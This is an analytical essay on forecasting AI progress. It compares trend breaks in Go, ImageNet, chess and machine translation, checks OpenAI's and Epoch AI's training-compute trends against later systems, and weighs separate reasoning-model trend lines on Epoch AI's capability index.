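AlphaGo, which combined neural networks with tree search, beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, a 9-dan professional, 4–1 in March 2016. In Scientific American's *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time*, David Fotland, who wrote another Go program, called the first result "completely unexpected and unprecedented". The advance looks less dramatic on the handicap scale. By March 2016 AlphaGo was at least 3.5 stones stronger than Crazy Stone had been two years earlier, while the long-run rate of one stone a year would have added two. AlphaGo was therefore at least 1.5 stones, or a year and a half of progress, ahead of the trend. The lead could be larger, since AlphaGo may have been well above 9 dan.

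Much of the jump came from hardware. The largest version of AlphaGo used 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics chips. Apart from a Facebook program that ran on 64 graphics chips, Brundage found no earlier program that used graphics chips or more than about 36 processors. He thinks AlphaGo with 48 processors and a single graphics chip would have been only slightly better than Crazy Stone and Zen. DeepMind also had a team of 15 to 20 people, while individuals or pairs had written most of the earlier programs. Brundage therefore suggests tracking several records, such as the best result with a small computer and the best with a huge one. A forecaster who mixes them could credit a better method for gains that came from a bigger budget.

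Go programs also improved faster after the switch, at least for a while. In January 2016 Facebook's neural program held a rank of 5 dan on a public server, two or three grades higher than a few months before. At that pace, the remaining four grades would have taken roughly half a year, so a forecaster using only neural programs would have been about right. In May 2017 a later AlphaGo beat the top-ranked human player, and in October DeepMind announced a version that won 89 of 100 games against the May one, according to Grace. That corresponds to a gap of

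400 log₁₀(89/11) ≈ 363 Elo points

which is about five times what a year's growth in computing power was worth in Thompson and colleagues' data. Games between two versions of the same program tend to exaggerate the gap, and two versions hardly make a trend. But DeepMind wasn't the only one improving. In July 2017, two other programs, Zen and CGI, each beat a 9-dan professional 2–0 without a handicap, as computer-go.info records. Go therefore had a moderate level shift, and probably a steeper slope for a year or two after it.

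### Image classification

The ImageNet contest began in 2010 and measured how often a program failed to name the object in a photograph when it was allowed five guesses. The best error rate was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011, both from non-neural systems. AlexNet's was 16.4% in 2012. (The same team also entered a variant with an error rate of 15.3%, which some sources use instead.)

AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* is part of a project to find jumps worth more than ten years of earlier progress. It concludes that AlexNet wasn't one. The error rate fell by 2.4 percentage points from 2010 to 2011, and continuing that trend in a straight line would give 23.4% for 2012. AlexNet's error rate was 7.0 points lower than that, which is equal to 2.9 years of progress at the earlier rate (7.0/2.4).

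A straight line in percentage points is probably the wrong choice, because cutting an error rate from 50% to 49% is much easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%. AI Impacts therefore also tried the logarithm of the error rate and its reciprocal, and got jumps of four and six years.

All three results depend on how much the best error rate fell in a single year. If the 2010 winner's error rate had been 27.2% instead of 28.2%, the jump on the reciprocal scale would have been ten years. AI Impacts acknowledges this weakness and calls the shape of the earlier curve "entirely ambiguous".

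The other entries from 2012 offer a little more evidence. The best of them had an error rate of 26.2%, slightly worse than the 2011 winner's 25.8%. If we count 2012 as a year in which the older methods made no progress, they gained 2.4 points in two years instead of one, and the drop from 25.8% to 16.4% equals twice as many years of progress at their rate.

| Scale | Jump in years, trend from 2010–2011 | Jump in years, trend from 2010–2012 | When the 2010–2011 trend reaches 5.1% |
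|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 2.9 | 7.8 | 2020 |
| Logarithm of error rate | 4.1 | 10.2 | 2029 |
| Reciprocal of error rate | 5.7 | 13.5 | 2059 |

With one more year of data, AlexNet passes the ten-year threshold on both of the scales that AI Impacts considers more plausible. So "no discontinuity of more than ten years" fairly summarizes what two years of contest results can establish, but it's weak evidence that progress was continuous. Another contest, PASCAL VOC, started in 2005 and has a longer record. Grace reports that progress at locating objects in its pictures was slow in 2011, and negative for some objects. This fits the idea that the older methods were stalling, but PASCAL VOC used a different measure, so we can't simply combine its results with ImageNet's.

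The last column of the table shows when the old trend would have reached 5.1%, the error rate of a trained human. The dates span almost forty years, and all of them are later than 2015, when a neural network reached an error rate of 4.5%. Error rates fell by about 35% a year between 2012 and 2015, compared with 9% between 2010 and 2011. Image classification therefore had both a large level shift and a change in slope, though the size of the slope change again depends on the scale. In percentage points, the yearly drop rose only from 2.4 to 4.0.

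### Chess

Chess has by far the best record of the four. The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) has rated programs since the 1980s by having them play thousands of games against each other. Its first leader, in 1984, was a dedicated chess computer with a rating of 1,631, according to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*. By July 2020 the leading rating was 3,558, an average gain of 54 points a year.

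AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* treats the series as a straight line and finds no jump equal to more than ten years of normal progress between 1984 and 2018. The largest jump, in 2008, equaled four years and had nothing to do with neural networks. SSDF started using faster test computers at about the same time as it added a strong new program, Deep Rybka 3. The average program on the list gained 120 points, more than two years of normal progress, presumably because of the new computers. A jump can therefore come from a change in the test as well as in the method.

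Neural chess programs were at first much weaker than conventional ones. Giraffe, which used a neural network to evaluate positions, had a rating of about 2,400 in 2015, roughly the level of the best programs in the late 1990s. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and in December 2017 DeepMind, which built it, estimated its rating at just below 3,500. Volunteers then built Leela Chess Zero on the same principles. Stockfish, long the strongest program with hand-written evaluation rules, added a small neural network in September 2020 and dropped the last of its hand-written evaluation in 2023, though its search is still conventional.

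At the end of 2017, a forecaster could have predicted the best rating for 2020 from either the neural trend or the older one. Neural programs had gained about 1,100 points in the previous two years, and three more years at that rate would have taken them past 5,000. Adding the older trend's 54 points a year to AlphaZero's rating gives about 3,660. The forecast from the older trend was off by about 100 points, and the neural one by more than 1,500. Giraffe and AlphaZero weren't on the same rating list, but correcting for that couldn't close such a large gap. The neural programs had improved so fast because they were catching up, and AlphaZero used far more computing power than Giraffe. Any forecast fitted only to a new method's results runs a serious risk of the same error if the data start when the method is still weak.

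Faster computers are one reason the old rate carried over so well. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* compares versions of Stockfish from the past decade and attributes between 30% and 50% of progress in computer chess to computing power. That part of the progress doesn't depend on hand-written rules, so it could continue through the switch to neural networks.

SSDF ratings have hardly changed since 2020. Adrien (2024) reports 3,586 for Stockfish and 3,582 for Leela Chess Zero in November 2024, when the earlier trend would have given about 3,790. Both programs used neural networks by then, although the article presents the result as a tie between brute-force calculation and neural networks. The slowdown is unlikely to mean that neural networks are bad at chess. The best programs draw most of their games against each other, which keeps their ratings close together, and SSDF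 only changes its test computers occasionally. Chessdom's *New record* reports a rating of 3,707 for Stockfish on another list, with different opponents and hardware, so that figure can't extend the SSDF series.

Our World in Data's *Highest chess rating ever achieved by computers* (2024) combines neural and non-neural programs in a single series of the top-rated programs on the SSDF list from 1985 to 2023. The entries up to 2019 come from a Chess.com video and were copied by hand. Pooling the programs works well in chess because ratings did not break upward from their trend when neural networks arrived.

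### Machine translation

The usual measure of machine translation is BLEU, which compares a program's output with a human translation of the same text. If *pₙ* is the share of the output's *n*-word sequences that also appear in the human version, then

BLEU = *B* × (*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃*p*₄)^(1/4)

where *B* is a penalty for output that is too short. The result is between 0 and 1, and people often multiply it by 100.

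BLEU scores for machine translation are comparable only on the same text. In the evaluations run by NIST, the US standards agency, the best score for Arabic to English was 0.48 in 2008 and about 0.40 in 2012. Translation software surely didn't get that much worse, but the test had changed, so a trend line through these scores wouldn't measure progress.

The clearest comparison of phrase-based and neural translation comes from a set of news articles prepared for a 2014 workshop and used by researchers for years afterward.

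| System | Year | English to French | English to German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best phrase-based system | 2014 | 37.0 | 20.7 |
| Google's neural system | 2016 | 40.4 | 26.3 |
| Transformer | 2017 | 41.8 | 28.4 |

An earlier neural system from Google scored 34.8 in French in 2014, about two points below the best phrase-based result. Neural systems then gained almost three points a year and overtook phrase-based ones, so their arrival didn't produce a jump in scores on this test.

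We have no phrase-based results on these articles over several years, so our estimate of how fast those systems were improving is partly guesswork. Grace quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who recalled a translation researcher being pleased with a score of 0.37 when the competition had 0.35. A colleague told Davis that gaining two points was really hard. If phrase-based systems had gained one point a year, which is a generous assumption, they would have reached 39.0 in French and 22.7 in German by 2016. Neural systems scored 1.4 points higher than that in French and 3.6 points higher in German. Progress seems to have sped up, though not by very much in French.

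Human judges saw a much bigger improvement than BLEU scores showed. In Google's own tests on simple sentences, the 2016 system made on average 60% fewer errors than the company's existing phrase-based system. BLEU measures how closely a translation's wording matches a human one, so it may understate the improvement when good translations use different words.

### How long AI took to pass humans

AI Impacts also studied how long AI took to get from the level of a human beginner to that of the best humans. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) covers the period from 1957, when a program had a rating of around 800, to 2006, when Rybka 1.2 reached 2,902, above the highest rating any human has had. AI Impacts doesn't count Deep Blue's win over Kasparov, because a single match can't prove which player is stronger overall. *Time for AI to cross the human performance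 range in ImageNet image classification* (2020) reports the shortest time. AI Impacts also gives a figure for the video game StarCraft.

| Task | From | To | Years | Methods used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Above the best human, 2006 | 49 | Search with hand-written evaluation |
| Go | Beginner, before 1987 | Best human, 2017 | More than 30 | Mostly non-neural, then neural networks from late 2014 |
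| StarCraft | Beginner | High professional | About 20 | Mostly hand-written programs, then neural networks |
| ImageNet | Untrained human, 2012 | Trained human, 2015 | 3 | Neural networks |

Neural networks passed humans quickly on some tasks, while other methods took decades on others, but the difference in speed may not be due to the method because the tasks differ in other ways. The main difference is how AI Impacts defined the human range. For ImageNet, the lower end is the median of five people who tried the task, an error rate of 19%. The upper end is the better of two researchers who had practised on a few hundred pictures. In chess, the upper end is the best player in history, and people train for a lifetime at chess but not at labelling ImageNet photographs.

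The time it takes to cross a range is its width divided by the rate of progress:

*T* = *W* / *b*

From 1957 to 2006, chess programs gained 43 Elo points a year and crossed a range of about 2,100 points. If the range had been more like ImageNet's, from a beginner at 800 to someone with a few weeks of practice at 1,200, they would have crossed it in about nine years without any change in method.

We can also compare methods over the same ImageNet range. At the 2010–2011 rate, which earlier methods set, reducing error from 19% to 5.1% would have taken 15 years on a logarithmic scale, or about six in percentage points. Neural networks therefore probably covered the range two to five times as fast as earlier methods would have, and the rest of the difference from chess comes from the task and the choice of range. A reciprocal scale gives 43 years, which would attribute nearly all of the difference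 to method. These estimates are imprecise because the earlier rate is based on only one year of progress.

The three-year figure is fragile as well. The five untrained people had error rates between 11% and 26%. If AI Impacts had used the worst of them, the crossing would have started in 2011 and taken four years. The trained human labelled 1,500 pictures, so the standard error of the 5.1% is

√(0.051 × 0.949 / 1,500) ≈ 0.6 percentage points

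and the network that passed this level in 2015, at 4.5%, was only one standard error better.

Go is the best case for separating the effect of the method from the effect of the task, because both kinds of program played it. The older programs had passed human beginners by 1987 but were still only strong amateurs in 2014. Neural programs went from very weak in 2008 to superhuman in 2017. This suggests that method matters a lot, but some of the neural programs' faster progress came from better hardware and more money. If processor power doubles every two years, computers became more than 10,000 times as fast between 1987 and 2014. DeepMind also spent much more than earlier teams had.

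### Facts about the task and facts about the method

Older results are still useful when the old rate isn't, because some of what they measure depends on the task and not on the method. The clearest example is where humans stand on the scale. Before anyone had a good neural Go program, handicap games had already shown that the best programs were 3.5 stones behind top professionals. The half-year estimate for Facebook's program combined that scale with a rate from neural data. In general, a forecaster can write

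*T* = (*H* − *y*) / *b*

where *H* is the human level, *y* the current level of neural systems and *b* their rate of progress. Old data can supply *H*, while *y* and *b* have to come from neural systems, at least once there are enough of them. *H* can move a little. AI Impacts notes that top chess players learn from programs, so the human record is probably higher than it would have been without them.

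How much a measure can improve before it stops being informative also depends mostly on the task. An error rate can't fall below zero, and in practice it stops falling earlier if some labels are wrong. If ImageNet errors had kept falling by 35% a year, the rate would have reached 0.5% by 2020, but AI Impacts reports that progress slowed after 2015. Chess ratings have no known upper limit, but non-neural programs were already drawing many of their games against each other in the 2010s. A forecaster could have guessed from this that rating gains would shrink, whatever method came next.

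Old results can also show how much harder one version of a task is than another. The best phrase-based system scored 16.3 points lower in German than in French. A forecaster in 2016 who knew Google's neural score in French, 40.4, but not in German, and who assumed the same gap, would have predicted 24.1 for German. The true score was 26.3. A forecaster who ignored the phrase-based results and expected the same score in both languages would have missed by 14 points. The gap had many possible causes, including German grammar and the amount of training text, but most of it remained after the change of method.

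It is hard to tell whether a limit comes from the task or from the method. In 2012 Davis wrote that the best software for vision and language tended to level off "considerably below human abilities", with some important exceptions. His example was programs that extract facts from news stories, which had gone from about 40% accuracy in 1979 to the mid-60s more than thirty years later, though he warned that the figures weren't comparable. Grace wrote in 2013 that progress in machine learning was steeply diminishing when measured by percentage accuracy. AI Impacts later added a note to *Trends in algorithmic progress* saying that machine learning progress seemed to have sped up since then.

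Grace also cites Roger Moore, a speech researcher who thought in 2012 that error rates in recognising conversational speech were approaching a limit between 20% and 50%. By 2016 a neural system from Microsoft had an error rate of 6.3% on recorded phone conversations. People transcribe such recordings with an error rate far below 20%, so the recordings clearly contained enough information for programs to do better. When programs stall well below human performance, the method is probably what limits them, and a forecaster shouldn't assume that the next method will stall at the same level.

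## Training compute before and after 2012

Task results are hard to extrapolate because tests change and error rates can't fall below zero. Training compute has neither problem. Researchers first published its growth rate in 2018, so we can check how well that rate predicted the compute used to train later systems.

### A break within neural network history

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) estimated the training compute of well-known systems that used a lot of it for their time. AlexNet, for example, went through its 1.2 million training images 90 times. Running the network on one image took about 0.75 billion multiplications, each paired with an addition, and learning from the image took three times as much work as running it. The total is

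1.2 million × 90 × 0.75 billion × 2 × 3 ≈ 5 × 10¹⁷ operations

OpenAI also estimated AlexNet's training compute from the number of chips, their speed and the number of days of training. This estimate differed from its other one by less than 10%.

On the line of best fit, training compute doubled every 3.4 months from 2012 to 2018, which is growth of 11.5 times a year. Moore's law, a rule of thumb for progress in computer chips, gives a doubling every two years, so better chips would account for a factor of 1.4 a year. OpenAI thought the remaining factor of 8 came mainly from developers paying for more chips and running them in parallel.

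Training compute could not have kept growing eightfold a year for very long. OpenAI estimated that the hardware for the largest training runs cost a few million dollars and that the world spent a trillion dollars a year on hardware, and concluded that absolute limits were far away. But a $5 million cost that grows eightfold a year passes a trillion dollars in about six years. OpenAI itself suggested only that the trend could continue for several more years.

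An addendum extended the analysis to systems from 1959 to 2012. Their training compute doubled about every two years, roughly in line with Moore's law, with little visible slowdown during the AI winters. The estimates for the older systems are accurate only to about a factor of ten, but compute grew so much over those five decades that these errors have little effect on the estimated growth rate.

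The older systems named on OpenAI's chart are neural networks, so the break at 2012 is not a switch from older AI methods to neural networks. These systems include the perceptron, NETtalk (which learned to pronounce English text), ALVINN (which steered a vehicle), TD-Gammon (which played backgammon) and LeNet-5 (which read handwritten digits). OpenAI left out expert systems because it was measuring training compute.

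A forecaster who used only neural network data would therefore still have had the break in the series. It helps here to ask what caused the growth instead of sorting systems by technique, because the technique stayed broadly the same while the amount of hardware increased. Before 2012, researchers rarely trained networks on graphics chips. Most results from 2012 to 2014 used one to eight of them, and large results from 2014 to 2016 used 10 to 100.

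Growth in model size also sped up, but at a different date. In Epoch AI's data on parameter counts, the size of language models doubled about every year and a half until sometime between 2016 and 2018, and every four to eight months after that. The leading language models were already neural networks by then, so limiting the data to neural networks would not have separated the two trends either.

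### A larger sample

OpenAI based its original trend on 15 systems. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) collected data on 123 systems and divided them into three series.

| Series | Systems in the fit | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All systems, 1952 to 2010 | 19 | 21 months | 17 to 29 months |
| Regular-scale systems, 2010 to 2022 | 72 | 6 months | 4 to 9 months |
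| Large-scale systems, late 2015 to 2022 | 16 | 10 months | 8 to 17 months |

Systems qualified if they learned in some way, even if they weren't neural networks. Sevilla and colleagues cite early work that didn't use neural networks, including Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program, which tuned its own evaluation rule, and the 2001 Viola–Jones object detector, which combined many simple image features.

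Even so, their early series grew at about the same rate as OpenAI's, which listed only neural networks. The fit used just 19 systems, so a few unusual ones could have changed the estimate noticeably, but apparently they didn't. This makes sense for training compute, since everyone who trained a system in those decades bought much the same computers. Researchers had also trained support vector machines on graphics chips by 2008, so even that hardware wasn't exclusive to neural networks. The agreement doesn't show whether these systems' performance improved at similar rates.

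Training compute began to grow faster when deep learning arrived, but there was no visible jump in its level. The doubling time is 5.6 months if the fast period starts in 2010 and 5.7 months if it starts in 2012, so the choice of start date makes little difference. Large-scale systems, by contrast, started 100 to 1,000 times above the existing trend, when companies such as DeepMind began to spend far more than others had. Their training compute then seemed to grow more slowly than that of other systems.

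Sevilla and colleagues first picked out the large-scale systems by eye, then found a numerical cutoff that selected the same ones. Grouping data after the fact like this can mislead a forecaster, but two other cutoffs changed the large systems' doubling time only slightly, from 10.3 months to 10.7 or 11.6. It is less clear that there should be two groups at all, because the data also fit a single trend in which training compute doubled every 3.7 months until the end of 2017 and every 4.5 months afterwards. Sevilla and colleagues prefer two groups but say they are not confident in the distinction.

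The larger sample shows that OpenAI's estimate was accurate for the period it covered. From AlexNet to AlphaZero in December 2017, the training compute of the 31 systems in the sample doubled every 3.7 months. For the seven large-scale systems from the last two years of that period, it doubled every 3.0 months, with a 95% interval of 2.1 to 3.5, and the fitted trend line explained 95% of the variation. For the 15 large-scale systems from the next four years, it doubled every 8.7 months.

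The tightest fit in the analysis produced a very poor forecast. Its interval was narrow because the seven data points lay close to a line. The interval couldn't account for the chance that companies would stop raising their budgets so quickly, because that hadn't happened yet.

### Checking the projections

OpenAI's trend ended with AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program from October 2017 that learned Go by playing against itself. GPT-4 came out 65 months later, in March 2023. Compute that doubles every *T* months grows over that time by a factor of

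2^(65/*T*)

which is about 570,000 for a doubling time of 3.4 months, 1,800 for six months and 6.5 for two years.

Lyzhov (2021), in *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, found that the compute of the largest training runs had doubled less than once in the nearly three years since OpenAI's post. At the fastest rate, one doubling every 3.4 months, it would have doubled ten times.

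Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train. Estimates for AlphaGo Zero differ by a factor of more than 200. OpenAI's figure of 300,000-fold growth in compute from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero implies about 1.5 × 10²³ operations. This is consistent with Lyzhov's finding that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. It is also consistent with Epoch AI's *Tracking large-scale AI models*, which shows game-playing systems passing 10²³ operations before any language model did. But Epoch AI's newer table lists 6.5 × 10²⁰ for AlphaGo Zero.

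The table gives no reason for the change, but the new figure may leave out the games AlphaGo Zero played to produce its training data. Its successor, AlphaZero, ran its network about 800 times to choose each move in such games, while learning from a position takes about as much compute as three runs. If AlphaGo Zero was similar, leaving out the games would lower the total by a factor of a few hundred, which is about the size of the change.

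The first two rows of the table below use the two figures for AlphaGo Zero. The other rows avoid the problem by starting from different systems. OpenAI's and Epoch AI's figures for Google's neural translation system of September 2016 agree to within a few percent. The last row runs from GPT-3 to Grok 4, a language model that xAI released in July 2025, whose training run is the largest known to Epoch AI.

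| From and to | Months | Actual growth | Actual doubling time | Error at 3.4 months | Error at 6 months | Error at 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (older figure) to GPT-4 | 65 | 140 times | 9.1 months | 4,100 times too high | 13 times too high | 21 times too low |
| AlphaGo Zero (newer figure) to GPT-4 | 65 | 32,000 times | 4.3 months | 18 times too high | 18 times too low | 4,900 times too low |
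| Google translation to GPT-4 | 78 | 3,200 times | 6.7 months | 2,500 times too high | 2.6 times too high | 330 times too low |
| GPT-3 to Grok 4 | 61 | 1,600 times | 5.7 months | 160 times too high | 1.4 times too low | 280 times too low |

In the first row, a forecast based on six years of recent neural network data is wrong by a factor of 4,100, while one based on a trend going back to 1959 is wrong by a factor of 21. A short window of relevant data can therefore do much worse than a long one. But with the newer figure for AlphaGo Zero, the short window does better.

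A little algebra shows why the ranking changes so easily. If compute really doubles every *T* months and a forecaster assumes *F* months, then after *h* months the forecast is off by

*h*(1/*F* − 1/*T*) doublings

The 3.4-month and two-year rates are equally wrong when the actual doubling time *T* is about six months, because 1/*T* is then halfway between 1/3.4 and 1/24. The short window gives the better forecast if compute doubles faster than that, and the long window does if it doubles more slowly. Some of the actual doubling times in the table are shorter than six months, and others are longer.

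The older figure is probably the right one for testing OpenAI's trend, because OpenAI fitted its line to numbers that included the practice games. But AlphaGo Zero was an unusually expensive system to start from. Rough estimates collected by Sevilla and colleagues put its training cost at $35 million, against $4.6 million for GPT-3 three years later. Extrapolating from the most expensive project of its time tends to produce forecasts that are too high.

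Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* excludes AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master because most of their compute went into simulated games. With the two programs included, growth looks faster before their release and slower afterwards, and the best-fitting trend slows in 2018. Two unusual systems, both neural networks, are thus enough to create an apparent structural break.

The estimate of GPT-4's training compute is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to its methods, classes it as speculative, which means its 90% interval runs from 1/31 of the estimate to 31 times the estimate. If GPT-4 used 14 times as much compute as estimated, the 3.4-month rate would be more accurate than the two-year rate in the first row as well. In the third row, 2.7 times as much would be enough.

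The six-month rate does best in the third and fourth rows, but it had an advantage because Sevilla and colleagues fitted it to data up to early 2022, which covers most of the years in the table. Their results need to be tested on later systems.

The large-scale series ended at about 8 × 10²³ operations in early 2022. About 41 months later, training Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶. Doubling every 10 months would give 1.4 × 10²⁵, too low by a factor of 36. Doubling every six months, the rate of the regular systems, would give 9 × 10²⁵, too low by a factor of between five and six. Both errors are partly due to comparing the middle of a group with the largest known run, but this affects the two forecasts equally.

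The 72 regular systems gave a better forecast of Grok 4's compute than the large-scale systems did, even though the large-scale systems were more like Grok 4. A forecaster in 2022 might reasonably have preferred the large-scale series, because the next record-breaking language model would clearly be a large-scale system. But that series contained only 16 systems, and Sevilla and colleagues had warned that its apparent slowdown might be noise.

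More recent data also support the six-month rate. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of notable models has grown 4.4 times a year since 2010, doubling every 5.6 months. For leading language models since 2020, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gives growth of five times a year, or a doubling every 5.2 months. The 90% interval is four to six times a year, or a doubling every 4.6 to 6.0 months.

On these figures, the best window for forecasting compute in the 2020s started around 2010 and included more than a decade of ordinary systems as well as famous ones. It was better than both the whole record since the 1950s and the few years that looked most relevant. This would have been harder to see in 2018, when the period of fast growth was only six to eight years old.

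### Returns to compute

Many people took OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling as a sign that very capable AI would arrive sooner than they had thought. Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, used it to argue that near-term AGI was plausible. In a guest post for AI Impacts, Ben Garfinkel pointed out that the same data could support the opposite conclusion.

Suppose that scores on some test rise by seven points a year, and that all of the progress comes from compute. If compute doubles every two years, each doubling adds 14 points. If it doubles every 3.4 months, there are about 3.5 doublings a year, and each adds only two points. Learning that compute has grown faster than we thought should therefore lower our estimate of what each doubling achieves, because the total improvement is the same.

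The forecast stays at seven points a year as long as compute keeps growing at the same rate. But if budgets stop rising and compute goes back to doubling every two years, progress falls to one point a year. Faster growth is also harder to sustain, so the slowdown should come sooner. Garfinkel considers this pessimistic reading something like the default, because people usually worry when a field needs rapidly growing inputs to keep making progress. He gives the example of drug development, where spending has grown exponentially but the rate of new discoveries has not.

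His argument assumes, following OpenAI's post, that compute is the main driver of progress. If better algorithms and more data also contribute, a slowdown in compute has a smaller effect. In the earlier formula *b* = *kg* + *r*, a higher estimate of *g* lowers the estimate of *k* only if *r* is held fixed.

Garfinkel also describes how faster growth in compute could make AGI arrive sooner. Suppose we had independent reasons to think that a certain amount of compute, perhaps comparable to what the human brain uses, was nearly enough for a system with most human abilities. Faster growth would then let us reach that amount in, say, five years instead of ten. This argument works only if we can estimate the threshold, if compute reaches it before money runs out, and if that much compute really is almost sufficient. He doubts that anyone can make a convincing case for all three. He adds that OpenAI's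 data cover only the best-funded projects, so they are of little use for predicting progress if it depends more on the compute available to a typical talented researcher.

Compute grew more slowly than OpenAI's trend, doubling every 5.2 months, or 2.3 times a year instead of 3.5. If compute were the only driver of progress and its returns stayed constant, AI should have progressed about two-thirds as fast as it did before 2018. We have no single measure of performance that covers both periods well enough to test this.

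Within the language model era, though, performance and training compute have grown at different rates. METR estimates that time horizons have doubled more than twice as fast since 2024 as they did over 2019–2025 as a whole. Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown steadily by five times a year since 2020. A forecaster who had predicted this growth in compute exactly, but assumed that each doubling would keep improving performance by the same amount, would have missed the acceleration in time horizons.

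## Reasoning models and the choice of starting date

Something other than training compute probably made time horizons grow faster in 2024. The usual explanation is reasoning models, the narrowest of the nested classes a forecaster could use. GPT-4 and o1 are both large neural networks trained on text, but a forecaster still has to decide whether they belong in one trend. Forecasters have more evidence for this decision than they had for Go or ImageNet, because dozens of reasoning models and dozens of non-reasoning models have scores on the same scale.

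### Four measures and eight curves

In April 2026 Epoch AI compared candidate trends on four measures of progress: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a measure it built from several mathematics tests, and one it built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine learning problems that models solve by writing code.

The ECI and the two purpose-built indexes rely on item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula used for the ECI:

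expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* the difficulty of the benchmark, and *α* how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model should score 50% when *C* equals *D*. Each model gets a single *C*, so a forecaster can put two models on one chart even if they have no benchmarks in common.

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure.

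| Curve | Formula | Progress it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | *a* + *bt* | Constant |
| Separate lines | *a* + *bt*, fitted twice | A jump and a new rate with reasoning models |
| Bent line | One line, or two that meet at a break | A new rate from a date the data choose |
| Log-augmented line | *a* + *t*(*b* + *c* ln *t*) | Slowly accelerating |
| Quadratic | *a* + *bt* + *ct*² | Accelerating |
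| Power law | *a* + *b*(*t* + *t*₀)^*p*, with *p* > 1 | Accelerating |
| Exponential | *a* + *b*e^(*ct*) | Accelerating by a steady percentage |
| Hyperbolic | *a* + *b*/(*t*₀ − *t*) | Infinite at date *t*₀ |

Epoch AI tested the curves out of sample with an expanding window. For the ECI, the first window closed in June 2024. Each curve predicted the later scores, then the window grew by one observation and the test was repeated. The main metric was the root-mean-square error over the six months after each window closed, a period Epoch AI chose in advance.

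A company that releases models more often can appear to progress faster, so Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways. One version used only models that set a record, another used the main numbered releases of three large developers, and two turned the records into daily series. All four led to the same broad conclusions.

Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best on the ECI, the time horizons and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. On WeirdML V2, a single line predicted best.

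The winning curve benefited somewhat from hindsight. The first windows for the ECI and the time horizons closed before OpenAI released o1-preview, and nobody in June 2024 would have proposed a separate line for a kind of model that didn't exist yet. The result is good evidence that forecasters should separate the two groups now, but much weaker evidence that they could have predicted the change.

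Epoch AI also tested whether a different curve ranked first when it dropped one observation at a time (or a tenth of a daily series). Several accelerating curves came close to the best on individual measures, so Epoch AI says it can't pin down a precise growth rate. This matters a great deal for long forecasts, because a straight line and a hyperbola can fit three years of data about equally well, but the hyperbola reaches infinity at a finite date.

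The division into two groups also doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. Within a few months, developers began to use more computation for each answer, to train models to write out their reasoning, and to rely much more on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and its training rewards successful attempts. The data can't separate the effects of these changes, so when a forecaster credits "reasoning" with the whole speed-up, any of them may be responsible.

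All the measures that sped up rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers. That makes these fields well suited to reinforcement learning, and developers have deliberately worked on them. Progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 trial of six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own staff. None met the standard expected of an employee, including the two with the highest ECI. A single trial can't show how fast models are improving, but this one is a reason not to assume that they are improving at office work in general as fast as the ECI is rising.

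WeirdML V2 may test a skill on which progress didn't speed up. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training hasn't focused on working under such limits. But there was only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a break hard to detect. WeirdML scores also rise slowly as general capability improves. In Epoch AI's current ECI model, a system needs to gain about 35 ECI points to raise its expected WeirdML score from 20% to 80%, compared with 13 points for ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. The lack of a visible break on WeirdML is therefore weak evidence that there wasn't one.

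### Fourteen points a year, or six

In September 2026 Epoch AI published separate ECI trend lines for reasoning models, which rose 14 points a year, and for other models, which rose 6. Each line goes through the models that set a record for their group when they came out, 13 reasoning and 10 non-reasoning. When the first reasoning models appeared on 12 September 2024, their line was 4.7 points above the other, a gap equal to about nine months of progress at the non-reasoning rate.

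The slope soon matters more than the jump. After *t* years the gap between the lines is

4.7 + (14.2 − 6.4)*t*

so by September 2026 it had grown to about 20 points, of which the original jump made up less than a quarter.

The table below shows three forecasts that someone could have made from Epoch AI's scores in August 2025, just after OpenAI released GPT-5. One fits a single line to every record since GPT-4, another uses only the six reasoning models that had set records by then, and the last extends the line for non-reasoning models. Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 in June 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September, according to *Alexander Barry*, Epoch AI's page on the researcher who leads the index.

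| Line | Points a year | Forecast for June 2026 | Error | Forecast for September 2026 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All record-setting models | 12.4 | 158.5 | 4.0 too low | 161.4 | 4.6 too low |
| Reasoning models only | 14.0 | 162.0 | 0.4 too low | 165.4 | 0.6 too low |
| Non-reasoning models only | 6.4 | 143.7 | 19 too low | 145.2 | 21 too low |

Six data points produced a very good forecast, although seven had produced a terrible one for training compute. The accuracy was partly luck, since the slope through the six reasoning models has a standard error of 1.5 points a year, and errors of two or three points wouldn't have been surprising. The exercise also uses Epoch AI's 2026 score estimates, which differ a little from those available in August 2025. Still, the single line was about four months behind by September 2026, and the gap was widening.

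Epoch AI's own projection has also been accurate so far. Its trend line, whose last data point was Claude Fable 5, projected a score of 165.3 for 3 September 2026, with a 90% interval of 162.0 to 170.8. GPT-6 Astra scored close to the middle of that interval.

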